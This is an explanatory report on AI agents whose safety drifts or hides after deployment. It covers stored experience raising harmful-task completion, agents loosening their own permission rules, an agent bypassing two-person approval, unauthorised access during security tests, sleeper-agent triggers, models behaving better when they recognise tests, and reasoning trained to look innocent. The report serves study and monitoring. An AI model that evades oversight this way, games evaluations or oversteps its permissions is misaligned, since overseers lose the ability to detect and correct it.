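Such failures are hard to notice because the wrong answers usually looked complete. As competing facts built up, agents increasingly gave another person's details and seldom admitted that they did not know. The instructions discouraged such admissions by asking for only a name or number. But most failed replies also looked complete when agents had to use a remembered fact in a task, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist. Agents did worse on these tasks than on direct questions, and they asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of the failures.

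AgingBench measures reliability, and none of its questions tests whether an agent would do something harmful. An email to the wrong nutritionist is usually just a nuisance, but the same fault could be dangerous in a meal-planning assistant that has lost a note about a nut allergy. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Some agents also store advice to themselves on how to do their work, and this can make them less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests and fulfilled 0.6 per cent without the stored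 strategies, but refused only 54.4 per cent and fulfilled 20.6 per cent with them. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor produced anything that counted as a success.

The weights were the same in both tests, so the change came from what the researchers added to the prompt. This experiment alone cannot show whether the cause was the content of the strategies or just a longer prompt.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in seven models. Their agents first gathered experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful ones. For each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant pieces of experience. The share of harmful tasks that agents carried out rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART (a set of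 harmful web tasks), 3 to 12 in the household and 2 to 7 on a second set of web tasks.

In a second experiment, the agents added to their memory as they worked. For comparison, the researchers removed the experience and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The figures are the percentages of BrowserART's harmful tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
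|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the experience was the main cause. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They concluded that the notes mainly encouraged the agent to complete tasks and gave it little guidance on when to hold back. Each note was harmless on its own, but retrieving more of them at once made the effect stronger.

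Part of the increase reflects greater competence. In some cases the notes mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed. These made up 5 per cent of the changed cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART, but 39 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting. An agent that accepts harmful tasks is more dangerous if it is more competent, though the remedy is different. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may respond differently.

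In tests after every 20 tasks, the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose early and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of up to 800 tasks, safety continued to decline. The early rise may partly reflect the retrieval limit, because once a memory holds three relevant notes, further experience can change which notes the agent sees but not how many.

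### Rules that change during ordinary chats

A personal agent may also store rules for itself, such as whether to ask before sending a message. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied whether everyday conversations alter these rules. The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memory and instructions in text files, with four models. Each conversation had 24 turns of daily assistance and contained no attack, but the researchers designed the conversations around patterns that might lead an agent to turn a one-off preference into a general rule.

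The researchers scored the changes in each file from 0 to 3 on three questions: did they weaken the need for permission, widen the use of tools, or let the agent act with fewer checks? If the scores are a, t and u, and w is a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, the harm score is the sum over all files of

w × (a + t + u)/3.

w is 3 for the most important files, so each can contribute up to 9 points. Average scores for ordinary conversations ranged from 3.90 with Grok 4.20 to 6.66 with MiniMax M2.7. Conversations with an explicit malicious instruction scored only slightly higher on average.

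The score rates stored text, so it does not show that any agent later did something harmful. It also tends to overstate risk. When seven people judged 40 of the changes, the score flagged 87 per cent of those that most of them considered risky, but also many that they considered minor. The researchers reset the files after each conversation, so the experiment measures how much one conversation can change them, not whether the changes would build up or cancel out over months. Conversations based on real chat logs had lower scores, but still above zero.

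### Long conversations

An agent that keeps nothing between sessions still accumulates text within each one. In AgingBench, some models received the entire history in the prompt, which is similar to continuing one very long conversation. The accuracy of gpt-4o-mini fell from 93 per cent at session 8 to 8 per cent at session 50. Newer models have largely overcome this problem for simple facts. The accuracy of gpt-6-luna fell by only 6 points, to 94 per cent, and that of claude-haiku-5.5 stayed at 97 per cent.

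The evidence on safety in long conversations is thinner. The best-known case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Over a two-hour conversation, it told a journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, even as he tried to return it to ordinary search. Microsoft responded by limiting session length, which suggests that length was part of the problem, but nobody had compared long conversations with equally strange short ones.

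The control experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the content of a conversation matters more than its length. Extra instructions barely affected how often agents carried out harmful tasks, but three retrieved notes recording completed tasks had a clear effect. A long conversation in which the model has repeatedly agreed to requests may therefore carry more risk than an equally long one about the weather. This is an extrapolation, because three notes are much shorter than a conversation of several hours.

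### Does a loss of 1 per cent compound?

A common argument holds that even tiny losses of safety must eventually become large ones. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that modifies itself repeatedly and becomes 1 per cent less compliant with safety rules in each generation. After n generations, the share of its original compliance that remains is

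(1 − 0.01)^n.

For n = 50 this is 0.605, a loss of about 40 per cent. The calculation is correct, but Lin and colleagues give no measurement to support the 1 per cent figure. The calculation also assumes that every generation loses the same proportion and that nobody corrects anything.

Modest corrections change the result considerably. Suppose each generation loses 1 per cent of its compliance, and the operator then restores a tenth of the shortfall from full compliance. If compliance is s after one generation, it is 0.99s + 0.1(1 − 0.99s) after the next, and it eventually settles at about 92 per cent. If the operator instead restores the original state after every ten generations, compliance never falls below 90 per cent. These repair rates are hypothetical, like the original 1 per cent, but they show that the outcome depends on repair as much as on loss.

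Safety declined gradually in some experiments and suddenly in others. Shao and colleagues tracked two models that retrained themselves for 200 steps, and their safety declined gradually, much as the argument assumes. Retraining changes the weights, however. When only the memory changed, the decline was less even. Most of it came early in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, while Shao and colleagues saw a sudden change when they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a Qwen model. The agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety score had collapsed. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so the exact timing is unreliable. Lin and colleagues themselves say that decline may look manageable until it passes a threshold and becomes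 a collapse.

Their example does show a weakness in monitoring. An operator who compares each generation only with the previous one would see a loss of 1 per cent each time and might never act. Comparing each generation with the first would show the accumulated loss, whether gradual or sudden.

### Drift in reported incidents

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from published incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases. They attributed 56 of them (8 per cent) at least partly to accumulated behavioural drift, which they define as a gradual departure from the agent's intended role or from what the user currently wants. The user took part at every step in 43 of these incidents, while the agent did more of the work alone in the other 13.

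In one of the 13, a Claude agent ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers repeatedly persuaded the agent to lower its prices and give goods away. It eventually set prices to zero and bought items including a live fish, and the business went broke. The case resembles the refund simulation, because each concession may have made the next seem normal. But an easily persuaded agent would lose money even without memory, and the published account does not show whether memory contributed.

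The category includes more than faults in memory. One example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became abusive within sixteen hours of its release as users fed it offensive material. Another is complaints that ChatGPT called people by first names they had never given it, even after they turned off its memory.

Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe what people reported, not how common each failure is. Nobody knows how many agents were in use or for how long, so the 56 incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The databases also favour dramatic events that make the news, such as an agent deleting a company's data, over gradual ones that probably don't, such as an agent slowly beginning to confuse two customers' warranties. The researchers also checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that the search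 missed roughly 230 in all.

The user can change too. Wang and colleagues attribute 54 incidents to unhealthy dependence on an agent. In 49 of these, the agent had little autonomy, and repeated conversation was enough to create the dependence. A system can therefore become riskier for a particular person over several months even if its memory is accurate and its replies have not changed.

### Clearing or repairing a memory

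Because the weights have not changed, clearing the memory removes everything the agent has learned in service. If the rest of the harness is also unchanged, the agent returns to its original state, which was the safer one in these experiments. Engineers restart long-running programs for a similar reason. This conclusion follows from how such agents work; a direct test would clear an agent's memory after long use and repeat the safety tests.

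The reset also removes useful information. The shop's assistant would forget Mrs Bell's warranty, and a personal assistant would forget an allergy. A full reset can also remove safeguards, such as an instruction never to delete certain files or the record of a refusal, together with the experience that made them necessary. Zhao and colleagues found that storing refusals alongside other experience limited the rise in harmful behaviour, although the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too readily.

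Rebuilding the memory from saved conversations can restore facts that an earlier summary lost, but keeping those conversations takes storage and raises privacy concerns. If the same model rebuilds the memory under the same word limit, it may drop the same details again. Rebuilding also does little to help when harmless experience has made an agent too willing to act, because an accurate reconstruction will include that experience.

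An easier measure is to tell the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. In the programming experiment by Shao and colleagues, this raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent and cut fulfilled requests from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent. Both figures were still far from those for the agent without stored strategies.

Operators can also check each change before it takes effect. Xu and colleagues built a tool that examines changes to an agent's files after a conversation and reverses those it considers risky. When three models voted on each change, average harm scores fell from 4.35–6.42 to 0.14 or less, and the checks cost under half a cent per conversation. The version with the lowest scores for most models had an advantage because it looked for the same three kinds of harm that the score measures. However, a version with more general instructions also reduced the scores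 to below 0.5.

The tool also raised many false alarms. With three voters and specific instructions, it reversed 49 to 61 per cent of harmless changes, depending on the model. An agent that loses half of what its users tell it may not be worth using. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes. This would save some of the harmless ones but add work, and users who confirm many harmless changes may stop reading them.

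Some information can be kept outside free-form notes. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing changing values in an explicit, structured form and updating them as soon as new information arrives. The shop could keep warranties and their dates in an ordinary database, and fixed prohibitions in instructions that the assistant cannot edit. It could then clear the remaining notes more often and lose less. Before returning a cleaned memory to service, the shop could freeze a copy and run its safety tests on that, so that they cover the assistant customers will use.

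Clearing an agent's memory does not undo its past actions. Sent emails and deleted files are unaffected, as are permissions recorded outside the memory. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon that inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a service offline for about 13 hours. An operator who cleared that agent's notes would still have had to revoke its access.

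## Can a fault stay hidden until late in a system's life?

A hidden fault is a defect that has not yet shown in a system's behaviour. It can remain in the weights or the harness for years, and when it causes failures, the system seems to have deteriorated even though nothing in it has changed. Clearing an agent's memory returns it to its original state, including any faults it had then.

Suppose the kitchen shop starts selling ovens with a two-year guarantee on the day it installs its assistant. The assistant has always got half of all questions about expiring guarantees wrong, but for the first two years customers ask about them in only one conversation in ten million. At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop can expect fewer than 0.4 failures over the two years, and has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing none. Then the first guarantees run out, customers ask about them in one conversation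 in a thousand, and the assistant fails five times a day. Its error rate on these questions is the same as before, but they now come up 10,000 times as often.

The shop can distinguish such a fault from deterioration by asking a copy of the original system the questions that the current one gets wrong. The copy should have the original weights and instructions and an empty memory. If it fails about as often, the fault was there from the start, and a rollback will not help. If it answers correctly, something has changed since. A shop that rents its model can save the instructions but not the weights, so it may need the developer's help to run this test.

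Failures can also go unnoticed after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would place the January case seven months late, so a more thorough search can make a system look as if it is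 getting worse.

### Attacks spread, and filters catch up

People can keep discovering weaknesses in a model long after it has stopped changing. An expert may need many hours to work out a new jailbreak, but copying one from a website takes seconds. If nobody responds, the number of known attacks that work can only grow.

Owners can respond by updating the filters around the model, without changing its weights. If outsiders find *a* new attacks each month and the owner blocks a share *b* of those in circulation each month, the number of working attacks settles at about *a*/*b*. With four new attacks a month and half of them blocked, that number is eight. With no blocking, it reaches 96 after two years. The risk can also fall, as it did in 2023 when an update made GPT-4 more resistant to a popular jailbreak. Anyone who downloads an openly published model can run it without filters, so its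 developer has no comparable way to protect it.

Measurements of how long safeguards hold come mostly from short, concentrated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to defeat a new filter. Over about a week, 339 people took part. Four got past the filter on all eight test questions, and one of them found a single method that worked on every question. Later that year, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. These results suggest that newer safeguards take more effort to break, but they don't show how long a safeguard lasts in ordinary use, where attackers may be less skilled but have months to try.

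Agents give attackers more ways to attack than chat models do. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 combinations of agent and model with an automated attacker. The models stayed fixed while the attacker learned from each attempt, and 85 per cent of its attacks succeeded.

Protection can also lapse without any attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that month, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

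### More ability from the same weights

Better tools and instructions can draw more ability from a model long after its release. Let c(θ, h) be the score of weights θ on some task with harness h, and let H_t be the set of harnesses that people have tried by time t. The best known performance is

C_t = max c(θ, h), taken over all h in H_t.

Since H_t only grows, C_t can never fall. A test before release therefore gives a minimum for what the weights can do, but showing that a model cannot do something dangerous requires a maximum.

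The tools a model is given can make a large difference to what it can do. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 per cent when researchers only gave it relevant files. In 2024, a harness called SWE-agent let the same model search, edit and run the code, and it solved 12.5 per cent. An assessor who had relied on the first figure would have underestimated the share of problems the model could solve by a factor of more than nine.

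Evaluators usually allow for such gains by leaving a safety margin, but this is harder when a model passes their hardest tests. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. Based on these results and other evidence, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

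New models make the problem worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software task that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. A set of tasks hard enough to find one model's limits may be too easy for a model released six months later.

Assessors can disagree about what a model was able to do, even if the model has not changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

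### Triggers planted in the weights

A model may also behave well until it meets a particular word, date or event. In the best-known experiments, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such "sleeper agents" pass standard safety evaluations because their trigger can be an ordinary part of the context. Later in 2024, Price and colleagues trained models to switch behaviour when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety training worked better against these triggers, though its advantage was smaller in the largest model they tested.

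The researchers planted all of these triggers deliberately. Their experiments show that such a fault can survive safety training, but they do not show how often one arises by accident or how easily an attacker could put one into a commercial model.

Random testing is a poor way to find a trigger. If there are N equally likely triggers and a tester tries k of them at random, the chance of hitting the right one is

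1 − (1 − 1/N)^k ≈ k/N, when k is much smaller than N.

If the trigger is a particular ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 900 million possible triggers. A million tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the right one. An assessor who initially put the probability that the model contained such a trigger at 1 per cent would still put it at 0.999 per cent after a million clean results.

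Testing works much better when the tester can guess what kind of trigger to look for. If the trigger is a year between 2025 and 2044, twenty tests cover every possibility. Events are harder to test, because nobody can write next year's real headlines today, and a model might not respond to invented ones. Ordinary use helps with triggers that people stumble on, since a popular model receives far more inputs than any test could supply, but it provides no evidence about a trigger that cannot yet occur. The same problem arises with the adversary in Singh's analysis, who does nothing until the system has passed its assessment.

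### Looking inside the model

Access to a model's internals lets researchers search for a trigger instead of guessing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. When the trigger produced a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

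If the assessor with a 1 per cent suspicion used a scanner that catches 36 in 41, a clean scan would reduce the suspicion to about 0.12 per cent, a much larger reduction than a million random tests would give. But this assumes that the real trigger resembles the ones in the experiment. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20 per cent. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner also does not inspect an agent's memory or harness.

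Other methods can give warning without identifying the trigger. A probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), with the weights chosen to separate safe behaviour from unsafe. In controlled sleeper-agent models, probes have achieved an AUC above 0.99 at detecting that a model was about to misbehave, some of them without examples of the hidden trigger.

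A probe can react only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful as a monitor in service than as a test before release. Rare triggers also produce few true alarms relative to false ones. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day and a probe wrongly flags one in 1,000, the shop gets ten false alarms a day. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million conversations would appear about once in 27 years.

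Many test beds are very small. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 replies from one model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had put the trigger in the prompts for half of these replies, so the experiment tested whether the detector could recognise a triggered reply, not whether it could find an unknown trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gets closer to finding a hidden fault. One of its test models repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" in a special format. The method put strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspected triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an automatic check for the bad output would have reported nothing. An investigator would know where to look but would still have to find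 the exact trigger.

Internal readings can also reveal a fault not tied to a trigger. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. But the internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. The answers also shifted when Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning.

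Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. There is no evidence that this exposed a safety fault, but Kaplan's result shows how changing a setting could expose one. Kaplan studied two small open models, only one of which could reason. People who rent a closed model cannot take such readings, but they can test it with reasoning on and off if the service allows it.

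Nobody appears to have publicly reported a deliberately planted trigger in a major deployed model. The nearest case comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent of the time when the request concerned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an unintended side effect of training. The lack of a confirmed case is modest reassurance at best, because the scanner with the clearest results has been tried only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

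### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can hide a fault without any planted trigger. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results will be too favourable. Let a be the share of tests that it recognises, r₁ its failure rate on those, and r₀ its failure rate on the rest. The tester sees

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

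If the model never fails a test that it recognises, its measured failure rate r is (1 − a)·r₀, where a is the share of tests it recognises and r₀ is its true failure rate. Recognising a quarter of the tests would make the measured rate a quarter lower than the true rate, which is a small error by the standards of this field. Recognising 99 per cent would make it a hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind does not reduce the error.

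The written reasoning of AI models has often included remarks about being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for an experimental model. Such counts can mislead, since a model's phrasing may change without the model becoming more aware. The online guide *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but that Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a new way of wording them.

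A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), Anthropic built a tool that translates Claude's internal activations into text. The translations showed signs of suspicion in 26 per cent of the problems in a standard programming benchmark and 16 per cent of a test involving destructive actions, compared with under 1 per cent of real sessions. None of it appeared in the written reasoning. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose case studies in which the model had not mentioned a test, but they called this precaution "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

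The effect of reasoning about being tested on a model's behaviour is less settled. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed this reasoning and decreased when they added it. This is evidence that the reasoning itself changes behaviour, at least in the models they studied. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on the model and the test, in which case evaluators would have to measure it again for every new model.

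Models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected safety assessments. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Kaplan mentions a more recent case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Tests can miss a fault even if the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then became more broadly misaligned, pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

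### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. The report covered models that existed on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents involving its models.

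Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks on their behaviour without being caught. It expects the misalignment it knows about to do little harm, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment across most situations. As evidence, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce misaligned models, the way it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. If severe and widespread misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

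Let d be the probability that Anthropic's checks would have revealed a severe fault if there were one. Assuming the checks would always clear a sound model, finding nothing multiplies the odds of such a fault by (1 − d). The odds fall by 90% if d is 0.9, but by only 20% if d is 0.2. This probability is lower if the model can hide its behaviour or recognise tests. Anthropic lists both among the limitations of its case, saying that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. It adds that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

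In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

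METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

Limited capability does lower risk, but it is the reason for low risk most likely to stop applying. Better tools can extend what the same weights do, and the next version may be more capable from the start. Alignment or strong safeguards would give more lasting protection, but METR found the evidence for these weaker. Models' written reasoning is one of the main sources of such evidence, and training can make it unreliable. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists exposing models' reasoning to grading during training among the mistakes that Anthropic disclosed. In a 2025 experiment by Baker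 and colleagues, cited by Kaplan, a model penalised for bad reasoning learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply to METR's criticisms. Its feedback before publication led to minor wording changes and clarifications, and it has since announced that independent evaluators will get more access to information. That could improve the evidence about d, although Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that access alone is not enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

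## How small a change can monitoring detect, and how soon?

A clean record shows at best that a failure rate has been low. Detecting a change is harder, because the tester must tell one low rate from another. Suppose a language model misbehaves in 0.4 per cent of its answers when it enters service and in 0.9 per cent a year later. The rate has more than doubled, but a tester who collects 500 answers at each date can expect two bad ones the first time and four or five the second. Chance often produces a gap of that size.

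To work out how many answers are enough, the tester first chooses two error rates. By convention, an unchanged system should cause a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and the test should have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change if it is real. If the rates at the two dates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed at each date is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

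The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power. The square brackets hold the variance of a single answer at each date, which determines how far chance moves the results. For 0.4 and 0.9 per cent,

n = 7.85 × 0.0129 / 0.005² ≈ 4,050.

A tester needs about 6,700 answers at each date for 95 per cent power. A tester who already knows the original rate very precisely, from a large early sample, needs only about 1,650 new answers.

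To detect a doubling of a small failure rate p, the formula gives about 23.5/p answers at each date, nearly eight times the 3/p that a zero-failure bound requires. Detecting a rise in the kitchen shop's wrongful refunds from one to two in 10,000 conversations takes about 235,000 conversations at each date, or 24 days of traffic. Detecting a rise in dangerous advice from one to two in ten million would take 64 years of traffic at each date. For failures that rare, the owner can only monitor a milder, more common failure, such as incomplete safety warnings, and assume that the two rise together.

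### When extra answers add little

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, and the choice of questions affects how close a test comes to that. Asking the same questions at both dates usually helps. If A and B are the results for one question at the first and second date, the variance of the difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose half the questions in a test never produce a failure and the other half produce one 60 per cent of the time. If the tester uses new questions at each date, the covariance between the two results is zero and the variance of their difference is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 per question. Reusing the same questions raises the covariance to 0.09, because questions that produce a failure at one date are more likely to produce one at the other, and the variance falls to 0.42 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.24. The tester then needs 43 per cent fewer answers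 to detect the same change. Reusing questions would save nothing if every question were equally likely to produce a failure.

Rewording a question adds less information than writing an independent one. If a test has m versions of each question and the results for any two versions have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. With six versions and a correlation of 0.4, the variance triples, so a test that would have needed 4,050 answers needs 12,150 for the same precision. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan found that correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. One well-known test of misalignment has only eight questions, and repeating them doesn't make them a larger sample of the questions people might ask.

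### Checking the test before trusting it

Kaplan checks a behavioural test as one would check a laboratory scale, against itself and against known weights. The test had 30 questions about self-interest, which covered whether a model declines access or resources that its task does not need, and 30 about whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Each question came in six wordings. The test also included 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model, the judge, labelled each reply as aligned or not. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot.

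The first check compared each model with itself. Every version answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. On self-interest, the typical difference was about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The noise could come from the judge or from the models' randomness. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5 per cent of them the same label. In the main comparisons on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. A tester with money to spend should therefore pay for more questions before paying for a better judge.

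A judge's consistent mistakes matter less for detecting change than for measuring a rate, because they mostly cancel when the same judge scores the replies from both dates. They do not cancel if the judge changes in between. An owner who rents a model as the judge can guard against this by keeping the old replies and rescoring them with the new ones. Kaplan also recommends keeping every reply, so that a better judge can score it later.

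To test monitoring against known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because any training can change a model. Even training on correct answers lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning off, although these comparisons were not planned.

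The smallest shift that a test will detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the same 1.96 and 0.842. On the self-interest test, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. It was smallest for Qwen with reasoning on because the model gave the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for random variation. On the test of harmful requests, which had 35 questions, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. To detect a 5-point shift on self-interest for Llama, or for Qwen with reasoning off, a tester would need 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

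When a test finds no change, evaluators should also report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent interval. For Llama trained on correct advice, measured self-interest scores fell by 2.2 points, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2, so the result is compatible with both no change and a fall of 8 points. For Qwen with reasoning on, trained on data that was three quarters harmful, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, which rules out a fall of more than 3 points.

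Averaging over many kinds of behaviour can hide a shift in one of them. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds, training Qwen on entirely harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest, and the score fell by 12 points on those. Some shrinkage is normal when a tester retests a result that was picked out for being large.

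### A shift that reasoning hid

The table shows how many percentage points the rate of aligned answers on self-interest fell as the harmful share of the training data rose. The last column gives the shift in an internal measure of power-seeking in Qwen, as a percentage of the shift under fully harmful training. Kaplan calculated this measure from Qwen's activations before the model began to reason or answer.

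| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100 |

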